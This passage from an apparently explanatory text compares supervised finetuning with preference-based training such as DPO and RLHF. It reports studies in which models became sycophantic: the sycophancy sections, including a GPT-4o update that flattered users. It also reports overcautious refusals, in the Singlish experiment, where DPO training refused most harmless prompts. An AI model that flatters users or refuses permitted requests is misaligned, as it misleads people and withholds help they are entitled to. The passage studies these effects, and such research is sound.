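The reward ranks answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That might be true when raters are sometimes careless, but it isn't when nurses and patients disagree about particular answers for good reasons. Giving strong feelings more weight isn't always right either, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

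Real people are less consistent than the nurses and patients in the example, and their inconsistency contains some information. Someone who barely cares will choose almost at random, while someone who cares a lot will nearly always make the same choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far this helps. In their model, each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it isn't the strength of the KL penalty.)

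They define distortion as the best average value a model could achieve divided by the average it does achieve. If each user makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population on which the distortion is at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 5$, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, but the bound is still about 2.5. This means even the best method would achieve only about 40% of the possible average value on the least favourable population.

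Standard preference-based training, including DPO, has a worse guarantee. It optimises the model for what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose single set of preferences best fits everyone's choices. When training also keeps the model close to a reference model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

An alternative called Nash learning keeps the distortion near the lower bound. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the KL limit allows. But a guarantee about the average doesn't protect a minority. In the clinic's example, $a$ beats both alternatives 60 to 40, so Nash learning without a KL limit would always give $a$.

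Developers could also measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose, on the theory that a strong preference produces a quick decision. Under a standard psychological model of choice, this recovers the average preference of a mixed population without identifying anyone. The tests used synthetic data and a dataset of people's choices between earlier and later rewards. The method may be harder to apply to chatbot answers, because a slow choice could come from a long answer or a slow reader.

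Some users who prefer different answers may still accept the same ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that several answers to a prompt can be acceptable, which pooled comparisons hide. A nurse who prefers $a$ to $c$ might still be happy with $c$. The clinic could find out by asking people which answers they would accept as well as which one they prefer.

### Whose judgements count

InstructGPT was trained in 2022 on the judgements of about 40 contractors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, while PRISM, which aimed for demographic balance, has 27,172 from 1,500.

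In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters' backgrounds affect the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. An uncensored model had written the answers, sometimes with instructions, for example to be empathetic or to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

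People who rated the same answer gave it different ratings in 85.3% of cases. Some of the differences were related to gender, politics and race. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These differences in odds correspond to smaller differences in percentages. If 50% of women called an answer toxic, for example, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men did.

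The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. The effects, pooled over the seven models, were small but statistically significant:

| Ratings compared | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
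| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Each effect stayed within the quality that the group had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, didn't significantly change emotional awareness.

These results show that changing the raters changes the model, but not that one group's model is better. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to that of liberal or White raters. In a fairer test, members of each group would judge the models trained on their own group's ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so no group had a single view that a model could learn.

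How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Keeping only the majority's rating for each answer lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only answers on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039. Using every rating gives more training examples, which may explain part of the difference. But averaging the ratings for each answer lowered toxicity by 0.229 with no more examples than majority voting, so ratings that differ from the majority's evidently contain useful information.

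How strongly raters feel also seems to matter. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to two options and dropped the neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

### Ratings from the person who asked

Developers can settle whose judgements to use by letting each user rate the answers they receive. This way, developers don't have to guess what their audience wants. But users can mistake agreement for quality, so training on their ratings can make the model sycophantic.

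*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

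The other 804 participants read about an invented conflict and imagined being the person involved. They too rated sycophantic answers 9% higher. So hiring independent raters might not remove the incentive for sycophancy, especially if they are asked to imagine what the user wants.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can magnify a small preference for agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.3 more reward than correcting the user. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{3}$, or about 20, and the model then agrees 83% of the time. A model that already answers correctly with near certainty, agreeing only one time in 1,000, would still agree only 2% of the time after the same training.

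Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

This score gap predicted whether optimising for the reward would make agreement more or less common. The researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, agreement became more common where the reward favoured it and rarer where the reward favoured correction. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its SFT version did.

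Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Cheng and colleagues' two experiments don't settle the question, because they differed in the conflicts and the format as well as in the rater's stake in the conflicts.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

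OpenAI's usual checks also relied partly on what users liked. In a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

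A patient also can't mark an answer down for leaving out a warning she has never heard of. The clinic would need pharmacists to check for omissions, even if patients judge whether the answers are easy to understand.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which equals the 0.3 advantage in the example above. They didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, but a user's belief often shows only in how they frame a question.

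### Rewards that show disagreement

Developers can also change the reward so that it keeps some record of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

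where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A large $s$ suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data.

The researchers tested the method on the HH dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used $r^2$ to measure how much of the variation in value the answers themselves explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were pooled without labels showing which was which. The lower value for the pooled data indicated that the raters weren't all applying the same standard.

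A developer can use the spread of predicted scores to avoid answers that some raters would strongly reject. On prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range preferred it 13.4% of the time, and was only two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. Modelling the spread wasn't enough by itself, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used average scores.

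This kind of caution would suit the clinic if everyone rated the compromise 9 out of 10. But the cautious choice would still be the compromise if everyone rated it 1, because each alternative scores 0 with one group. Nearly everyone would then be dissatisfied, though nobody would get the worst possible answer.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

The clinic could instead fit separate rewards for nurses and patients, as long as it records who made each comparison. Without that record, it can't reliably recover the groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. In the example, 60–40 splits could come from two groups with opposite views or from one group whose members are all unsure. InstructGPT's labelers ranked three or more answers at a time, but the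 researchers split the rankings into pairs.

*Hidden Consensus* also mentions MaxMin-RLHF, a method for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. This method would choose the compromise if everyone gave it 9, but if everyone gave it 1, alternating equally between $a$ and $b$ would be better, because each group would then average 5. MaxMin-RLHF therefore still faces the problem of measuring how much each group values each answer.

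Rewards can also be tailored to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes each type of person by a set of weights on an answer's features, such as how much they value detail. A model then estimates a new person's weights from a few of their choices. A patient who twice picks the fuller explanation would get fuller explanations from then on. This method uses her choices rather than a guess based on her dialect or age, but the ratings again come from the person who asked, which creates an incentive for sycophancy.

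*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* observes that pluralistic methods change whose preferences are grouped together without fixing the voting rule that combines them. A separate reward for nurses would still use the same rule to combine the preferences of nurses who disagree.

### Comparisons from many countries

Collecting preferences from more countries brings in more views only if the candidate answers differ in ways people care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater can't show what they wanted.

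To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models, and nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

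They then tried to train two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of four kinds of values. They used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the candidate answer that better fitted the target. SFT on the chosen answers, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO all had little effect when models had written the candidates independently. The trained models beat the originals in close to half of the comparisons, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models.

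The results changed when the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the exact rates may partly reflect how it interprets each value. But every condition used the same judge, so this doesn't explain why varied candidate answers worked so much better.

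Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records which choices came from the same person, so developers can study disagreement and train rewards for individual users. If they pool all the comparisons into one reward, they will get another compromise between users' preferences.

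The clinic's candidate answers would have the same problem if they all came from its current model. Perhaps none of them would warn about cold remedies, and patients could then compare hundreds of pairs without having the chance to choose an answer that did. The clinic would have to write some candidates itself, or ask a model for answers that differ in what they assume the reader knows.

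## Supervised and preference-based training compared in experiments

Suppose the clinic has collected good comparisons from nurses and patients. It would still want to know how training on them affects everyone else who uses the website, such as a visitor asking about parking. There is an argument that these people have less to fear from preference-based training than from SFT:

1. In preference-based training the model learns from its own answers, whereas in SFT it learns from someone else's.
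2. Learning from its own answers changes the model less.
3. A model that changes less will treat users outside the training data much as it did before.

Experiments support fairly well the claim that a model changes less when it learns from its own answers. The rest of the argument is weaker, partly because much preference-based training doesn't use the model's own answers.

### Whose answers the model learns from

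Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written. Reinforcement learning normally works this way.

DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, and often other models wrote both answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller.

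Supervised finetuning can be on-policy. A developer can have the model answer each question several times, finetune it on the correct answers, and repeat the process as the model changes.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the effect of the source of the answers separately from the effect of the type of training. They trained a small Qwen model on science questions with four methods, then measured forgetting, the loss of ability on other tasks.

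| Method | Learns from its own answers | Also learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs, gave results similar to SFT, while those of 1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to SFT on a continually refreshed set of the model's own correct answers, were closer to reinforcement learning. So if the clinic ran DPO on a file of pairs by other writers, it couldn't assume the model would forget less than with SFT.

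### Why its own answers move a model less

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 40% of the time, correctly in an unusual wording 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness removes the wrong answers and can leave the two correct wordings in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%. SFT on answers from a demonstrator who always uses the unusual wording pushes that wording towards 100%.

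Both models are now always right, but they are at different distances from the original. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

after reinforcement learning, and $\ln(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the correct answers gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right. Under further mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the closest such model.

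Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning (SFT) on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task, with no KL penalty. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on older skills hardly moved. Models trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost older skills.

The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. It explained 96% of the variance in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers could work out which correct labels would change the model least, and a model trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The training answers therefore seem to affect forgetting more than the algorithm does.

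In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They did SFT on correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The losses are averages over tasks outside the training data, including two safety tests, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
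|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, the original model beat GPT-4 in 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT on general knowledge it won only 11.6%, compared with 41.2% after reinforcement learning, and after SFT on arithmetic puzzles it won none.

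To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. SFT on answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. The clinic could do this with questions that have a checkable answer, such as a dose.

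### Exceptions and disputes

A finetuned model's distance from the original only partly predicts how much it forgets. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.52. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on general knowledge, using a larger model's answers moved it further from the original than using its own initial answers (a KL divergence of 48.4 against 39.3), but it lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).

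Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a sharper exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier abilities than their SFT model, even though its answers had moved further from the original model's. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. They suggest that forgetting depends on damage to these internal components, which comparing outputs can miss. They tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and ran reinforcement learning after SFT, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point.

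The source of the training answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finetuning on answers written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like those of Qwen3-32B. On one test of difficult science questions, the finetuned Qwen model beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. For the clinic, these results favour examples that sound like its current assistant, with only the medical content changed.

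On-policy training alone may not prevent forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models avoided forgetting only when the researchers combined on-policy training with a large pretrained model and LoRA. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), helpfulness and safety scores fell as finetuned models moved away from their starting points, but larger models lost less.

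### Rewards that include style

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with right and wrong answers, but people who compare chatbot answers also judge their style. A proof in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this difference could matter.

They study a simple classifier with two possible meanings, such as "yes" and "no", and several wordings for each. The demonstrator always gives the right meaning but favours some wordings. The classifier scores every wording and gives the one with the highest score. For a prompt $x$, it answers "yes" if

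$$m(x) + \max_{a\in\text{yes}} s_a(x) - \max_{a\in\text{no}} s_a(x) > 0$$

where $m(x)$ is the lead that "yes" has on meaning alone, and $s_a(x)$ is the extra score for wording $a$.

Suppose the right answer to an old question is "no", and the classifier scores "no" 1 point higher than "yes" on meaning. If SFT on a new task has added 1.5 points to one phrasing of "yes" and nothing to any phrasing of "no", the classifier now answers "yes", a factual mistake it makes because it learned a habit of wording.

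Liang and colleagues proved that SFT can cause such mistakes on both the old and the new task, at least early in training. This happens when the new prompts, on average, lean towards a feature unrelated to the right answer, and the demonstrator prefers a particular wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it rewards all correct wordings equally, so it doesn't push the classifier towards any one of them.

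That protection depends on a reward that ignores style. If nurses prefer "1 g PO QDS" to a full sentence, a reward model fitted to their choices would reward that wording too. The proof also assumes a far simpler model than a chatbot. It gives developers a reason to use a separate check for facts, but a much weaker reason to expect that training on people's overall preferences will leave other behaviour unchanged.

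### Staying close to what?

Even if preference-based training changes a model very little, that helps other users only if the model it starts from suits them. The clinic would start from the model it finetuned on the pharmacists' answers. If that model leaves out the warning about cold remedies, a model that stays close to it will leave the warning out too.

SFT does not reward a model for keeping behaviour that is missing from the examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model that mixes an old kind of answer with a new one. When the training data contains only the new kind, the loss is lowest when the old kind has zero weight. A short training run won't get that far, but a later KL penalty measured from the SFT model will preserve whatever reduction in that weight has already happened.

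A small average change in a model's outputs can also hide a large change for a few people. Suppose training cuts the chance of a warning from 99% to 1%, but only on one prompt in a hundred. The KL divergence of the original model from the new one is about 4.5 on those prompts and 0.045 on average. A harmless change on every prompt, such as using one of two greetings 35% of the time instead of 50%, gives an average of 0.047. If the clinic looked only at the average, it would conclude that the new greeting pattern changed the model slightly more than the loss of the warnings did.

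On-policy training doesn't prevent a habit from spreading. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from rewarding the model's own answers, but it also appeared with users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. To find out which users a training stage affects, researchers have to measure the behaviour before and after that stage.

### Stances during SFT and preference training

*Value Drifts* compares how supervised and preference-based training affect the opinions a model expresses. The researchers trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was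 neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at training step $t$. The drift magnitude is the change between the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

The drift time measures how early the change comes. It is the number of steps until the probability is within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point, divided by the total number of steps in the stage. If the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 30% to 68% and levels off after a tenth of the steps, the magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 0.1.

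The researchers ran SFT on two popular datasets not meant to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its examples on the tested topics were neutral. In a sample of these neutral examples, 62% were refusals and the rest gave a balanced view. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that another OpenAI model generated, and 67% of its examples on the tested topics were supportive.

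The models took on the leanings of their training data. Finetuning Llama 3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Finetuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

Neither dataset is small, as the researchers used 255,751 examples from WildChat and 46,801 from Alpaca. On WildChat, they tested the models only once every 64,000 examples. The results therefore show that SFT sets stances early in a long training run, but not how much a few hundred examples would change them. Solaiman and Dennison's study, which used 80 texts, and Graham and colleagues' study, which used 200 economics answers, are better evidence of the effect of small datasets.

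### When preferences change a stance

*Value Drifts* then continued training the SFT models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH, using DPO, SimPO and PPO (reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty). The models' stances mostly stayed where SFT had left them, and the paper describes the changes as minimal.

Calling the effect of preference training "minimal" slightly understates it. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. The increase for immigration was larger than the one from SFT on Alpaca. DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13 in the same comparison.

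The preference data could explain the small changes. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or wording. To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive answer always marked as preferred and the other with the opposed answer always marked as preferred.

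Stances could now change a lot. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance rose in Llama 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies a preferred stance, particularly one the SFT model already favours, while PPO's KL penalty largely preserves what the model learned from SFT. SimPO stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin, which may explain why SimPO produces smaller changes.

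The claim that PPO preserves stances holds for some models but not for those that started from Alpaca. When the opposed answers were the preferred ones, PPO raised their share by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic, and it moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The paper reports identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so one set is probably a copying error.

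In these experiments, how much preference-based training changed a model's stances depended on the pairs. Stances stayed the same when the responses in each pair disagreed little about them, but when the responses disagreed more, just 9,453 pairs could nearly reverse a model's position on abortion. If the responses in each of the clinic's pairs differ mainly in whether they include a warning, training on them could change how often all users get one.

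### Which stage sets a model's behaviour

Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that SFT also accounts for most of the behaviour its safety tests measure in Gemini. The researchers ran only the SFT stage on the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of model scored very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming problem. The researchers also compared behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. They hadn't expected the result, and they caution against applying it to other model families or assuming it will hold for future versions of Gemini.

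Reinforcement learning may have affected the results even though the scores are similar. If earlier models trained with it wrote some of the SFT answers, SFT could be passing on behaviour those models learned from rewards. It is also impossible to tell from the overall scores whether the later stages changed the answers for one group of users.

Results are more mixed for open models whose developers publish a version after each training stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B's score for social stereotypes barely changed, from 0.591 after SFT to 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. But OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterwards. Other models had written the preference pairs used in DPO, and the title of the study that found this increase describes the data as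 neutral.

The content of the preference pairs seems to determine which behaviours change. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested for a bias towards harmless options across the training stages of two versions of OLMo. In the Instruct version, the bias stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply during DPO, where the pairs compared chat answers. The Think version went through the same stages without acquiring the bias, and its pairs compared strong reasoning with weak reasoning.

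### Dividing a small budget

The clinic's pharmacists have limited time, so it also has to choose between example answers and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran over 1,000 finetuning experiments on this choice. They started from base models with up to 8 billion parameters and split 100 to 20,000 training examples between SFT and DPO. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

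With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised finetuning (SFT) alone worked best. With more examples, using a larger share of them for preference training usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Using DPO without SFT worked badly, especially for mathematics. The base models often replied with just a number, and DPO penalised them for changing enough to write out their reasoning. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first raised mathematics scores by 15–20%. DPO's tendency to keep a model close to its starting point might protect other users, but it is a drawback when the starting model rarely produces the right kind of answer.

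After some initial SFT, comparisons were still better value than more example answers under most of the prices the researchers simulated. With GPT-4o, an example answer cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, the researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer and $0.67 for a comparison.

These results suggest that the clinic was right to use its 500 examples for SFT if it cared only about nurses. The study measured performance on the training task, so the best division for nurses could still be poor for patients. The clinic also started from a finished assistant, which already writes full answers and may need less SFT than a base model.

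*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) comes closer to testing several audiences. Teams built their own SFT and preference data, and the study compared each team's models on that team's prompts and on other teams' prompts. One team's SFT model beat the starting model by 64% to 2% on its own team's prompts, with ties or failures by both models making up the rest, but by only 21% to 10% on other teams' prompts. Adding DPO made little difference on either set. For a second team, the model with DPO beat the one without it by 40% to 22% on other teams' prompts. With only 50 to 100 prompts per comparison, the study doesn't show that DPO generally helps or harms people outside the team that built the data.

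In theory, a higher $\beta$ keeps a model trained with DPO closer to its starting point. To fit a pair that people rank the same way 90% of the time, DPO has to multiply the relative odds of the two answers by $9^{1/\beta}$, which is 81 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 3.5 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. Raghavendra and colleagues' results agree with this, since lower values let base models change enough to do slightly better at mathematics. *Value Drifts* reports that lower values instead kept stances closer to those of the SFT model. Because these results conflict, a developer should measure the effect of $\beta$ rather than rely on the theory.

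### Refusals in Singlish

An experiment from Singapore shows how preference-based training can harm the people it is meant to serve. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to stop SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian language model, from giving toxic answers in Singlish. They turned harmless and offensive posts from local forums into prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, and SEA-LION's original answers served as the preferred answers to the harmless ones.

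The researchers compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 25,000 new prompts, half of them harmless.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
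| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

Supervised finetuning (SFT) achieved most of what the researchers wanted. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made the model refuse more than two thirds of harmless prompts, which would make it of little use to Singlish speakers.

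The DPO-trained model refused harmless prompts largely because its training data contained none. DPO learns from pairs of answers, and the researchers had pairs only for unsafe prompts. Refusing every prompt therefore fit the data as well as refusing only unsafe ones. When the researchers removed the harmless prompts from KTO's training data, the KTO-trained model began to refuse them too. A fairer test of DPO would include harmless prompts with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal.

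Small differences in toxicity are unreliable here. The rates of toxic answers and refusals after SFT add up to more than 100%, so the toxicity detector must have flagged some refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive words. The paper's abstract gives a 99% reduction in toxicity for the best model, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The researchers reported refusal rates only for the Singlish prompts, so it is unknown whether people who write in Standard English would also have received unnecessary refusals.

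### The methods side by side

For the clinic, the choice of method matters less than whether the data include patients' questions and whether the candidate answers differ in their warnings. The table compares the main options. It relies on the theory of averaged preferences where no experiment has directly tested a minority audience.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to change | A minority audience | Evidence |
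|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on other writers' answers | Example answers; the best choice below about 1,000 examples | Wording, stances and sometimes unrelated abilities | Gets its share of answers if the data includes it, and otherwise whatever spreads from other groups | Strong on stances and forgetting, limited on real groups of users |
| SFT on the model's own answers, refreshed during training | A reliable way to pick good answers | The trained skill, with little forgetting | Keeps the treatment it had, including any omissions | Good for tasks with checkable answers, untested on audiences |
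| DPO on fixed pairs | Pairs of answers, usually after some SFT | Whatever separates preferred from rejected answers | Can lose to the majority when developers pool preferences; may face refusals if the pairs leave out its harmless questions | Good that the content of the pairs matters, mixed on how far the model moves |
| KTO | Answers labelled good or bad, preferably after SFT | Whatever the labels reward | Did well in Singlish when the data included harmless prompts | Mainly one experiment on one model |
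| Reinforcement learning | A reward and many answers from the model | Behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally | Can lose to the majority under a pooled reward with a weak KL penalty | Strong on forgetting with right-or-wrong rewards, weak for human preferences |
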